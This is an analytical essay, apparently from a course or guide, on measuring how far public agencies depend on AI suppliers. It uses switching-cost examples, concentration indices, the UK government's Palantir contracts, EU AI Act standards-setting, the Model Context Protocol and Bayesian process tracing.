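At the agency, an investigator would begin by listing the layers that the work relies on: chips, cloud computing, the model, data and staff skills. For each she would record the usable alternatives, the time and cost of switching, what the agency would lose during the switch, and what the supplier would lose if the agency left. The result might look like this (the figures are invented):

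| Layer | Usable alternatives | Switching time | Migration cost | Agency's loss during the switch | Supplier's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, which the cloud host buys from one maker | None that run the present model unaltered | Depends on the host | The host pays, but may pass it on | Unknown | Almost nothing |
| Cloud host | Two other hosts | 18 months | £3m | £100,000 a month | 0.1% of revenue |
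| Model firm | Three other firms | 9 months | £600,000 | £200,000 a month | 0.075% of revenue |
| Earnings data from a payroll company | Payslips from claimants | 1 month | £50,000 | £150,000 a month | 2% of revenue |
| Skills of two contractors | New recruits, after training | 6 months | £100,000 | £50,000 a month | 60% of their income |

The switching times should come from the engineers who would do the work, preferably from a rehearsal rather than an estimate. The agency could copy 500 closed files to a rival supplier's system, check whether they open, and time how long it takes before a caseworker can decide a claim there.

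An investigator can't just add up the rows, because some layers depend on others. If the agency's model runs only on the present host's machines, leaving the host means replacing the model too. The agency might finish both projects in 18 months by running them at the same time, but it would need 27 months if its engineers can't test a new model until the files have moved.

The model firm makes a good worked example. Suppose it withdraws its model. For nine months the agency spends £200,000 a month on temporary caseworkers, and it also spends £600,000 on moving to a replacement:

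(9 × £200,000) + £600,000 = £2.4m

The agency loses £2.4m, which is 6% of its yearly budget of £40m. The firm loses a contract worth £1.5m a year, which is 0.075% of its £2bn revenue. As a share of its resources, the agency's loss is 80 times as large as the firm's.

The figure of 80 depends heavily on what the investigator divides by. In pounds, the two losses are £2.4m and £1.5m, which looks much more even. If the firm has a division that handles public contracts and earns £30m a year, the division's head would lose 5% of her revenue and might fight hard to keep the agency. An investigator should find out who at the firm makes the decision before choosing a denominator. The firm may also lose less than £1.5m, because it would save the expense of serving the agency and might sell the same computing capacity to someone else.

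Switching time is uncertain too. If the engineers think replacing the model could take six to fifteen months, the agency's estimated loss is between £1.8m and £3.6m, or 4.5% to 9% of its budget. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting 6%, and it still shows that the agency has more at stake than the firm.

Advance notice makes leaving much cheaper. If the old model keeps running until the new one works, the agency might need only £50,000 of extra staff time a month, and leaving would cost £1.05m. Suppose the firm announces a higher fee nine months before a three-year renewal, and a rival would charge the old fee. Leaving would cost £350,000 a year over the three years, so the agency would save money by leaving if the fee rose by more than about 23%. If the firm instead threatened to switch the model off tomorrow, the agency would risk losing £2.4m. A clause guaranteeing nine months'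 notice is therefore worth up to £1.35m to this agency. Customers do lose access to models, as some of Anthropic's did in June 2026.

### What market concentration leaves out

Economists often summarise a market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. If the model firms open to the agency have 40%, 30% and 30% of the market, the index is

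40² + 30² + 30² = 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400.

A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten firms with equal shares score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-share firms that would produce the same score, which is about 2.9 here.

All three firms may run their models on chips from a single maker, in which case the index for the chips they use is 10,000. If the chip maker raises its prices, all three firms' costs rise, and switching between them doesn't protect the agency. A separate index for each layer would reveal this dependence, but only if the analyst includes the layers below the model.

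The index also omits switching time. The three firms that could supply the agency's model would score 3,400 whether the agency could switch between them in two weeks or two years. Inferring power directly from market shares would be the mistake Morriss warned about. Shares of sales can also exaggerate dependence because they leave out anything a customer could build for itself.

The combined market share of several firms isn't enough to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition* (Tan and Thelen, 2025) puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at two-thirds of the cloud market. The index must then be at least about 1,480, its value if the three had equal shares and the rest were split among countless tiny firms. It could be much higher, because the combined share doesn't show how much larger Amazon is than Google.

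*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), proposes a broader measure that would track the power of groups such as technology companies over time. The index would combine the bases, means, scope and degree of each group's power, which are close to the four things Dahl wanted in any full statement of power. It has no scores yet, and the paper recommends settling the details by the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions anonymously and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

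Such an index could show whether power over AI is becoming more concentrated from year to year. It would be less useful to an agency with a contract to renew, because a group's average score would be a poor guide to one supplier and one customer. Kim and colleagues also limit it to "episodic" power, which is power that someone exercises. A cloud host that has never had to threaten anyone might therefore score low, even though its customers can't leave. They acknowledge several other dangers, including reducing power to a single number or to resources such as money.

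The Ecosystem Graphs project may suit the agency's purposes better. It shows datasets, models and applications as points in a network, with lines for the technical dependencies between them. Such a graph could have shown the agency that three model firms depended on the same chip maker.

### Cloud firms, chip makers and states

Tan and Thelen argue that the three largest cloud firms have become more exposed to government power. Earlier platform companies owned little equipment and could move their operations to a country with lower taxes or lighter rules. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can't move their data centres, which need land, water and electricity wherever they are built. Together the three firms planned to spend well over $300bn on physical infrastructure in 2025. In Emerson's terms, they now have more at stake in their relations with particular governments and fewer alternatives to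 them.

Tan and Thelen suggest that this helps to explain why American technology leaders began to seek Donald Trump's favour. This is plausible, but they also offer other explanations, such as fear of reprisal and anger at the Biden administration, and don't separate the effects of each. The government also needs the firms, with which it has multibillion-dollar contracts, including for the military, so this is an example of the mutual dependence that Culpepper described.

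The leverage may not extend to every government with a data centre on its soil. Tan and Thelen report European fears that a hostile American administration could cut off cloud services and shut down parts of the European economy. A European government can tax or regulate the building, but it might still lose the services that run there.

A supplier's lost revenue can overstate its dependence on a customer, as in the case of Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia. The news site Business Insider estimated that Microsoft provided 19% of Nvidia's revenue in 2023. By the method used for the agency, Nvidia would seem to depend heavily on Microsoft. Tan and Thelen judge that Microsoft needs Nvidia more, because Nvidia's chips are far better than Microsoft's own and many other firms want to buy them. A supplier's loss should therefore include only the revenue it couldn't replace, which may be close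 to nothing if other buyers are waiting.

The cloud firms have responded much as Emerson would have predicted. Google and Microsoft have designed their own AI chips, partly to rely less on outside suppliers. They also joined with Meta, AMD, Intel and others to create a standard for linking AI chips inside data centres, and deliberately left Nvidia out.

Customers try to spread their risk too. Tan and Thelen cite a survey by Gartner, a market research company, in which as many as 81% of firms used more than one cloud provider. That figure doesn't measure how many firms could leave a provider, because a firm may use each one for a different task. A bank that keeps its payments with Amazon and its staff email with Microsoft uses two providers, but it can't make payments if Amazon fails.

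### Leaving Palantir: the housing ministry

Two British government contracts with Palantir, an American data software company, provide a check on such estimates. The government has left one and announced an end date for the other.

In 2022 Britain launched Homes for Ukraine, which let refugees stay with British hosts, and Palantir supplied the system that handled their data. The first six months were free, and contracts for £4.5m and £5.5m followed, according to daily.dev's *UK saves 'millions' of pounds by ditching Palantir for refugee system*. In *Palantir’s UK Troubles Expose the Limits of 'Free' Tech Deals*, the campaigner Martha Dark (2026) describes this as part of a pattern and quotes the government's chief commercial officer, who said in 2023 that offering services at no or nominal cost "to gain a commercial foothold" was contrary to the principles of public procurement. On Emerson's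 account, a free trial can create dependence before anyone has negotiated a price, because staff start using the system and data moves into it while the customer has nothing to object to.

The ministry had planned to find another supplier and calculated that this could be better value. UKAuthority's *DLUHC retains Palantir as IT supplier for Homes for Ukraine programme* reports the National Audit Office's finding that the ministry kept Palantir after looking into the matter. A government spokesperson told Tech Monitor that officials had extended the contract after the free period "to prevent a gap in services" and to keep guests and unaccompanied children safe.

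The ministry later managed to leave. MHCLG's *From emergency to sustainability* (2026), the ministry's own account, describes how a team started building a replacement in the summer of 2024, moved three years of data in phases, and launched the new system in September 2025. The exit took twelve to fifteen months from the start of building. It went that quickly partly because the team built only the features essential for the first day and already had three years of research on what users needed.

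The ministry says it is saving "millions of pounds a year" in running costs. It doesn't say how much the system cost to build, so outsiders can't calculate how soon the exit will pay for itself. It reports no gap in the service and quotes users who find the new system easier, though it presumably chose which users to quote.

When the ministry decided to stay, an investigator measuring its dependence would have found no good alternative. Within about two years the ministry had one, because it had paid people to build it. A measurement of dependence can therefore go out of date quickly, and the alternative may come from inside the organisation, where it wouldn't show up in market shares.

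### Leaving Palantir: the NHS

In 2023 NHS England awarded a £330m contract to a group led by Palantir for the Federated Data Platform, which links data across hospitals and helps staff schedule operations and discharge patients. A break clause allowed the government to leave the contract in early 2027. Engadget's *The UK will review its NHS contract with US software firm Palantir* reports that the government began reviewing the contract in June 2026, after a parliamentary committee called Palantir's growing role in the public sector an "unacceptable point of weakness". In July the Commons Health and Social Care Committee urged ministers to have a replacement ready by March 2027, according to a Register article reproduced on SoylentNews.

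Ministers decided to keep Palantir's NHS contract for longer, concluding that removing the company would be "too disruptive", according to The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract*, which cites the Financial Times. In November the health minister James Frith told Parliament that the contract would end in March 2029, according to The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029*. He said the government wanted "less dependence on any single supplier".

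The evidence suggests that NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, differ in how much they rely on the platform. The Week reports that 139 trusts were officially "live" on the software in June, but 52 of them used none of its applications. Those 52 would lose almost nothing if it disappeared. The committee noted the government's admission that some trusts already had capabilities beyond the platform's, and Dark reports that Greater Manchester called its own tools "years ahead". The other 87 trusts used at least one application, and some may rely on the platform for their daily work. A single estimate for the whole NHS would hide these differences, so the investigator should record each trust's dependence separately.

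How much a hospital depends on software is a separate question from how well the software works. NHS England credited the discharge tool with a 15% fall in delayed discharges, but the Health Foundation, a think tank, found no noticeable improvement compared with hospitals that didn't use it. The statistics regulator said NHS England lacked enough evidence for claims of this kind, and NHS England has dropped several of them. But even a tool that improves nothing can be hard to remove. If a hospital has thrown away its old scheduling system and trained everyone on the new one, switching could delay operations even if the new one was never better.

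The London Economic's *Ministers look to scrap Palantir's £330m NHS contract* quotes Louis Mosley, the company's executive vice-chair in Britain, as saying that what campaigners want "would harm patient care". He also said the software would deliver £150m in benefits by the end of the decade, a return of £5 for every pound spent. These are the vendor's forecasts, and they are hard to reconcile with the contract's price. At that rate of return, £150m in benefits implies spending of £30m, less than a tenth of the contract's value, and Mosley didn't explain which spending he was counting. Tom Watson, another Palantir executive, said after the November announcement that the company was proud of helping the NHS to deliver more operations and speed up discharges. The National Audit Office is due to report on the platform's rollout and costs this winter.

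How hard it would be for the NHS to switch suppliers depends partly on what it can take with it. TechRadar's *'NHS users report that it is awful to use'* reports that the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley, a critic of the deal, says the contract is a subscription that leaves the NHS with no software and no intellectual property when it ends. If he has read it correctly, a new supplier would have to rebuild the tools from scratch. Palantir says its software can process data only as the customer instructs, which bears on who may use patient data but doesn't answer Wrigley's point about the tools.

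The government's timetable is tight. Frith said the search for a replacement would begin in the second half of 2027 and last about eighteen months. A search starting in July 2027 would finish in January 2029, just before the contract ends, and one starting in December would finish three months after the contract ends. Neither would leave time for a migration as long as the housing ministry's, unless the eighteen months include the migration.

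The contract may oblige Palantir to provide up to 24 months of bridging support after a termination. The campaign group Foxglove says it does, according to *One end date is not an exit*, a critical commentary by europeanpowell that relies on press reports. If so, the government could have used the 2027 break clause and still had until 2029 to move, which would weaken the claim that leaving early would have been too disruptive. Someone with access to the contract should check this first, because it could change the estimated loss more than refining the arithmetic would.

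Palantir also has contracts to lose, so the government may have more bargaining power than its departments use. The same commentary lists a £240.6m agreement between Palantir and the Ministry of Defence, which officials awarded without competition and which also runs until March 2029. Palantir could lose one contract and keep the other if the two buyers negotiated separately, but if they negotiated together, it would risk losing both, worth up to about £570m, in the same month.

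## Judging who gains power from technical standards

A customer with several possible suppliers may still have no choice about the technical standard they all follow. A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as storing a record, testing a product or passing data between two programs. Organisations often adopt one because others already have. The people who wrote it then influence what counts as compatible, compliant or good, sometimes without selling anything to its users.

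### Why nobody wants to move first

The legal scholar David Singh Grewal calls the pull of a widely used standard "network power". His *Network Power and Globalization* (2012) treats a standard as the shared convention that lets members of a network coordinate, as a common language does. A standard gains value as more people use it. *Review of Network Power* (Carney, 2010) explains that a standard's growth also tends to eliminate the alternatives.

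Suppose ten benefits agencies send each other claimants' records when people move house, and all ten store them in the same format. Each agency gains 2 units a year for every other agency on its format, so each gets 9 × 2 = 18. A rival format handles self-employed income better and is worth 5 units a year to any agency that uses it, even alone. An agency that switched by itself would give up 18 to gain 5. If all ten switched together, each would get 18 + 5 = 23.

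| Other agencies already on the rival format | Value of staying | Value of moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 11 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 |
| 9 | 0 | 23 |

Once four agencies have moved, every other agency gains by following. But the first four would have only 11 units each while they waited, 7 fewer than before. A ministry could cover this loss by paying the four a total of 28 units a year until the rest followed. Once all ten had moved, together they would be 50 units a year better off.

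Grewal regards a choice to stay in such a situation as free but not voluntary, according to *Network Power*, a Carnegie Council review of his book. The agency actively chooses to stay, but the alternative is too burdensome. In *Network power and global standardization*, Grewal (2005) used the same idea to explain why activists objected to a proposed treaty on international investment. Brown (2010), another reviewer, thinks this kind of pressure can restrict people as severely as a ruler's commands.

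When nobody owns a standard, as with English, the pressure to use it is what Guzzini calls governance. But if a company owned the ten agencies' format, it could charge each agency almost 13 units a year before any of them would do better by leaving on its own. It could collect nearly 130 units a year in total, even though all ten would prefer the rival format, only because they can't arrange to switch together.

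Grewal expects a standard to crowd out others when it is easy to join but inflexible and hard to combine with them. A program that converted records between the two formats would weaken the owner's position. If the program preserved three-quarters of the value of exchanging records, an agency that switched formats alone would get 5 + 13.5 = 18.5 units, slightly more than it would get by staying.

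### Who writes the rules

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied private bodies that write rules for world markets, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Firms whose practice becomes the standard have little to change, but their competitors must pay to adapt. Büthe and Mattli argued that influence goes to those who hear about a proposal early and can present a single national position. European countries mostly had one main standards body each, which suited ISO's procedures. The United States had hundreds of competing ones, so American firms were often at a disadvantage despite the size of their market. In accounting, where the United States had one dominant standard-setter, American firms had the advantage.

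Standards also sort things into categories. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star describe a list of nursing tasks that researchers in Iowa compiled so that hospitals would recognise work they had overlooked. The list made nurses' work more visible, but it also made nurses easier to supervise, and any work the researchers left out stayed invisible.

A benchmark, a shared test for comparing AI systems, can have the same effect. Suppose the agencies choose models by their scores on 1,000 past claims, 50 of them from self-employed people. A model that gets half of those 50 wrong and everything else right scores 97.5%, so it ranks above a model that gets 97% right in every group. Whoever chose the mix of claims made that ranking possible, perhaps without thinking about self-employed people.

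To find out who gains power from a standard, an investigator can ask:

- Who drafted it, and who heard about the draft in time to change it?
- Who can amend it, block it or refuse to recognise it?
- What does an organisation lose by not using it?
- Does anyone who wrote it also sell a product that it governs?

A yes to the last question is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that the author did anything improper. People who build a product often know the most about how to test it.

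### European standards for the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for benefits. It leaves much of the technical detail to standards, which two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write through a joint committee called JTC 21. The organisations' members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries (Euronews, 2025).

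The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains how a standard gains legal effect. The Commission checks the finished text against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a firm following the standard complies with the requirements the standard covers. A firm may ignore the standard but must then demonstrate compliance some other way, which could be expensive for a small supplier without its own lawyers.

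The Commission cited the first such standard, EN 18286:2026, in October 2026. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. The benefits agency could learn something from a certificate of this kind about how its supplier manages quality, but little about whether the model decides claims correctly.

Critics say industry has too much influence on the committee. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, argues that corporations are writing the rules for their own products behind closed doors. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) gives the group's figures. Of 143 committee members, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%.

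In its reply to the European Ombudsman's inquiry into the group's complaint, the European Commission cited a questionnaire that the committee's own task group launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

Both majorities could be real, depending on how the 24 consultants are counted. Industry has 78 of the 143 members if they count as industry, but only 54, against 89 for everyone else, if they count as independents. It isn't clear how the questionnaire classified them. The two counts also may not cover the same people, since ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the committee at more than 300 experts. Outsiders can't check which count is right, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Even a list of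 employers wouldn't be enough to classify the consultants, because their clients matter more.

Headcounts are a weak guide to influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, whereas the environmental organisation ECOS seems mostly to follow the work without joining technical discussions. The EU helps fund their participation in standards work of every kind, with an average of €1.37m a year for ANEC and €833,000 for ECOS. The Commission acknowledges that the cost and length of the process still make it hard for such groups to take part.

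Companies on the committee also can't put a standard into effect by themselves. CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry, and then their national members vote. The Commission's observers on the committee can't vote and don't draft, but the Commission can refuse to cite the finished standard. National governments and the European Parliament can object even after the standard has been cited. The Commission has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, as unsuitable for Article 17 because it rests on a different idea of risk. So firms that already followed the ISO standard didn't gain a presumption of compliance with European law.

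The Commission defends industry's presence by saying that the work needs technical expertise and that private firms are the main users of the standards. It also rejects the campaigners' proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because these would exclude companies that supply AI systems. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't justify withholding the suppliers' names. On disclosure, the Commission argues that drafts have no legal effect and that releasing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In their statement, the two bodies cite their rule against sharing working documents with outsiders, and offer the public enquiry, a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers as evidence of openness.

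In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman accepts that the Commission has clarified how it monitors the work, but treats the closed minutes and membership as unresolved. In November, she announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she had asked the Commission for more openness. The minutes could show who proposed a clause, who opposed it and whether the final text changed. Without them, critics can show that companies had an opportunity to shape the standards, but they will struggle to show that any one company did.

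The committee also affected when the law applies. The standards were due in August 2025. The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay to their complexity, the need for agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements that no international standard covered. That October, CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

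The EU then postponed the rules themselves. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that obligations for high-risk uses will begin in December 2027 instead of August 2026, to allow time for standards and other support. Suppliers gained sixteen months, but that doesn't show that they caused the delay. To show that they did, an investigator would need evidence that particular members slowed the drafting and that legislators would otherwise have kept the original date.

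### Testing AI systems on someone else's terms

A supplier can influence what counts as a safe or accurate model by deciding who may test its models and how. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of authority over such tests. Design authority is the power to choose the tasks, the categories of harm and the scoring, while infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, money and model access that the test needs. They looked for both in the documents of twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes.

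In a July 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Another institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan researchers were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring tool. The division of work doesn't simply follow national wealth, since Canada also has no record of running models in any of the three exercises. The documents don't show whether it wanted to.

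Among the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but did not control its resources had partial independence at most. Only two projects had high independence. One, by Sunbird AI in Uganda, used about 20 hours of processor time that a foundation grant had paid for, so independence does not always require a huge computing budget. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the link between independence and control of resources follows from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests.

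The suppliers' role is clearest in Uhura, a benchmark that African researchers designed and used to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers used commercial interfaces, partly with free credits from OpenAI, and could study only the models' outputs. None of the five projects that benchmarked models' capabilities had documented access to a proprietary model before its release, so their findings came too late to affect the decision to release it.

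An evaluator who rejects a supplier's terms usually can't test a closed model, though she can still run an open-weight one on her own machines. Suppliers may have good reasons for restricting access, such as protecting trade secrets, but the restrictions still give them power over evaluators. Suppliers may not need to enforce the restrictions, because researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats, and some may avoid awkward findings to keep their free credits. One way to look for this anticipated reaction would be to compare what evaluators on free credits and evaluators who pay for access publish about the same model.

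The benefits agency is in a better position than most researchers because it is a paying customer. It could require a contract that lets an evaluator of its choice run 500 test files whenever the model changes and publish the results without the supplier's approval.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol is a set of rules for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a claims database. Anthropic released it in November 2024, free for anyone to use. Its competitor OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google and Microsoft later supported it. As more models work with the protocol, software companies have more reason to make their tools support it, which in turn gives model firms more reason to support it.

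Anthropic wrote the protocol and sells models that use it, so an investigator has reason to ask whether it gained power over its competitors. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body that it founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the non-profit Linux Foundation. The transfer ended Anthropic's ownership of the project but had less effect on who writes the rules. The foundation's board handles money and membership, while the protocol's maintainers kept control of technical decisions. At the time of the transfer, the lead maintainers, who had created the protocol at Anthropic, could veto changes.

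A list of proposed changes to the protocol, with each proposer's employer and whether the change was accepted, would be better evidence of Anthropic's influence than who owns the protocol. If proposals from Anthropic's staff usually succeed and similar ones from competitors usually fail, the company may still have considerable control. The comparison would have to account for the quality of the proposals, since people who designed a protocol may write better proposals for it.

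Refusing the protocol is also easier than leaving the ten agencies' format. The agencies had to choose between two formats, but a software company can support the protocol alongside its ordinary interface and add a rival protocol later. This limits how much anyone who controlled the protocol could demand.

### When an open standard makes leaving easier

The same kind of standard can reduce a supplier's power. Suppose the benefits agency's model has to work with eight internal systems, including the claims files, payments and letters. If the supplier built all eight connections with a proprietary protocol, the agency would have to rebuild them to use another supplier's model. If they used an open protocol that both suppliers support, the agency could keep most of them.

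In the earlier calculation, a sudden loss of the model cost the agency £2.4m, made up of nine months at £200,000 a month and £600,000 for the move. Suppose that rebuilding the connections accounts for four of those months and £320,000 of the moving costs. If an open protocol removes that work, the loss becomes

(5 × £200,000) + £280,000 = £1.28m.

The agency's loss falls by nearly half, so the model firm can't press it as hard at the next renewal. Even with the protocol, caseworkers still have to learn how the new model makes mistakes, and the agency still needs eighteen months to leave its cloud host.

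A specification labeled "open" may still give one supplier power over its customers. The agency could test this by asking a rival firm to connect its model to copies of the eight systems, using only the published rules. If two of the eight fail because the current supplier added private features, the agency still partly depends on that supplier. The agency could also check how long other firms take to support each new version of the specification. If the drafter's own product is always ready on the first day while competitors need six months, the drafter may be using the standard to stay ahead, or it may only have done more of the work.

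Another test is whether agencies that use the standard change suppliers more often than similar agencies that don't, or get better terms because they could leave. If the standard has made leaving easier, at least one of these should be true. If their suppliers' prices rise just as fast and nobody leaves, something else is keeping them there. Agencies might also be able to change suppliers easily but have no say in the standard itself. With an open licence they could copy the old version and keep using it after an unwelcome change, but an agency that did this alone would be in much the same position as the first of the ten to change formats.

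## Testing whether dependence changed an outcome

A customer can depend heavily on a supplier and still make the decision it would have made anyway. Suppose the firm that supplies the benefits agency's model raises its £1.5m yearly fee by 20%. A rival offers the same service at the old price, but the agency renews with its current supplier for three years. On the earlier figures, with nine months' notice, switching would have saved money only if the fee had risen by more than about 23%, so the cost of leaving is enough to explain the renewal. But the officials who signed may not have calculated that cost, and may have renewed just because they liked the model.

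Investigators can use process tracing to test whether dependence changed an outcome. This means checking rival explanations of the outcome against evidence about the steps that led to it.

### Four explanations for one renewal

Dependence changed the outcome if the agency would have picked the rival had it been able to switch quickly and at no cost. Officials usually anticipate how losing the model would hurt them, so nobody at the firm has to mention it. Lobbying changed the outcome if the agency would have picked the rival had the firm's staff not lobbied officials.

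The model's advice may have changed the decision. An official comparing two long bids might ask the model the agency already rents, built by one of the bidders, which bid is better. Or the agency may have agreed with the firm on the merits, in which case it would have renewed even if switching had been free, the firm had not lobbied and the model had given no advice.

| Explanation | What it should leave in the record | What would count against it |
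|---|---|---|
| Anticipated loss of the supplier | Estimates of switching time, entries in risk registers and options that officials dropped as too disruptive, all from before the decision | Officials thought they could leave easily |
| Lobbying | Meetings and calls from before officials made up their minds, and the firm's own phrases in official papers | Officials had settled on renewal before the firm approached them |
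| Advice from the AI system | Logs of the query, and passages of the model's answer in the paper that went to the decision-maker | Officials had finished ranking the bids before anyone asked the model |
| Agreement on the merits | Test results that favoured the firm, and the same choice by agencies that could switch freely | The agency's own evaluators scored the rival higher |

An investigator who finds a logged query can run it 100 times, then swap the names of the two firms and run it another 100 times. If the model picks whichever bid carries its maker's name, it is biased towards its maker. This doesn't show that its answer changed the decision, because the official may have ignored it.

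Several of these explanations can be true at once. A lobbyist might win the renewal by reminding officials how long a replacement would take. In that case, neither the lobbying nor the dependence would have been enough alone. *Understanding Bayesianism*, a defence of the use of probability in process tracing, discusses when rival hypotheses exclude each other and how to judge among more than two. For the agency, it's simplest to add the combination as a fifth explanation, "lobbying that worked only because the agency couldn't leave", and to define the other four to exclude it.

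### Evidence an explanation must pass, and evidence that nearly settles it

If officials renewed because they feared losing the model, they must have believed beforehand that losing it would hurt. Emails showing that they expected a replacement to take a fortnight would count heavily against this explanation, even if engineers later estimated nine months. Political scientists call this a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to remain plausible. Passing it is only weak support, since officials who renewed on the merits may have had the same worry.

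A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be hard to explain if dependence had made no difference. For example, an official might have written before the renewal that the rival's model was better and cheaper, but that the agency should renew anyway because it couldn't switch in time. Most officials never put such a thing on paper, so failing to find it counts only slightly against the claim that dependence changed the outcome.

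Most documents fall somewhere between the two. An investigator can weigh one of them with Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose she has read the contract and the bids, and puts the probability that dependence changed the renewal at 0.30. She then finds a memo from before the decision in which an official gives the risk of losing the supplier as a reason to renew. She judges that such a memo would turn up with probability 0.60 if dependence mattered and 0.15 if it didn't. The new probability is

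(0.30 × 0.60) / [(0.30 × 0.60) + (0.70 × 0.15)] = 0.18 / 0.285 ≈ 0.63.

In 1,000 renewals like this one, dependence would matter in 300, and 180 of those would leave a memo. It wouldn't matter in the other 700, but 105 of those would leave a memo too. Dependence would therefore matter in 180 of the 285 renewals with a memo, or 63%.

The same calculation shows how the three kinds of evidence differ. All the probabilities here are invented, and each row starts again from 0.30:

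| Evidence | Probability of finding it if dependence mattered | Probability if it didn't | Result if she finds it | Result if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials believed that leaving would be slow or costly | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| A memo gives the loss of the supplier as a reason | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| A memo prefers the rival but recommends renewal because the agency can't move in time | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

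The figure of 0.15 covers lobbying, AI advice and agreement on the merits together, and a memo isn't equally likely under each. A lobbyist might well have suggested the argument to the official who wrote it. Separating them gives this (leaving out the combined explanation for simplicity):

| Explanation | Probability before the memo | Probability of such a memo | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
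| Dependence | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Lobbying | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| AI advice | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Merits | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The memo makes agreement on the merits much less likely but barely changes the probability of lobbying. The investigator should therefore look next for evidence that distinguishes dependence from lobbying, such as the diary of the official who wrote the memo.

These numbers are judgements. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, treat a probability as a rational degree of belief given limited information, so two careful people with different information can start from different figures. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, finds the logic useful even for researchers who never write down a number, and quotes a colleague's remark that it makes explicit the judgements they had to make anyway. Fairfield (2015)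 tried both the tests and the arithmetic, and asks to what extent either makes an argument more transparent than an ordinary narrative does.

For an agency with a few important documents, the arithmetic is probably worth doing, mainly because it shows when evidence is weak. If the agency's template requires every renewal paper to discuss losing the supplier, the memo is just as likely whether or not dependence mattered, and the probability stays at 0.30. A second memo as strong as the first would raise the probability from 0.63 to 0.87 if its author reached the view independently, but would leave it at 0.63 if he copied the paragraph from the first memo.

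### The bank bailouts of 2008

The 2008 financial crisis allows a comparison between the American and British governments, which both wanted large banks to accept public capital. They wanted this even of healthy banks that would have preferred to do without it, because if only weak banks took the money, everyone could see which banks were weak. The healthy American banks accepted, but in Britain HSBC refused, and the government had to give up its preferred plan.

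*Structural power and bank bailouts* (Culpepper and Reinke, 2014) attributes the difference to where the banks expected to earn their money. Britain was a relatively small part of HSBC's business, so HSBC could defy the British government. The large American banks needed their home market and couldn't defy its regulators, so American taxpayers got to share some of the gains when the banks recovered.

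Culpepper and Reinke compared the terms of the American and British bailouts, and which banks could refuse them, and rejected the common view that the American bailout proves large banks dominate American politics. Looking only at who received public money would have supported that view, because banks received it in both countries.

Healthy banks in both countries had reasons to say no, so agreement on the merits doesn't explain why only the American ones said yes. Lobbying doesn't seem to explain it either. Woll (2016) compared national bank rescues in the United States and Europe and found that differences in lobbying can't account for how the rescues varied. But two countries differ in many ways. For example, American officials may have had stronger legal threats available, or made them more skilfully. It would help to have evidence from inside the banks that executives were thinking about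 future income when they decided.

Someone investigating an AI supplier can look for a similar pair of demands. Suppose two governments each ask the supplier to let outside auditors inspect its systems. The first is expected to provide 30% of the supplier's revenue over the next five years, and the second 1%. If the supplier accepts the first demand and refuses the second, its dependence on the first government's money probably made the difference, provided that the audits would cost about the same and expose the same secrets. The supplier should also be in good financial health at the time, because one that is about to run out of money might accept anybody's terms.

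### Chile's tax reform of 2014

In *Structural Power in Latin America*, Fairfield (2016) applies her point about officials' perceptions to taxation. Structural power is weak or irrelevant when officials don't expect a tax reform to reduce investment, and even expert economists may disagree about whether it will.

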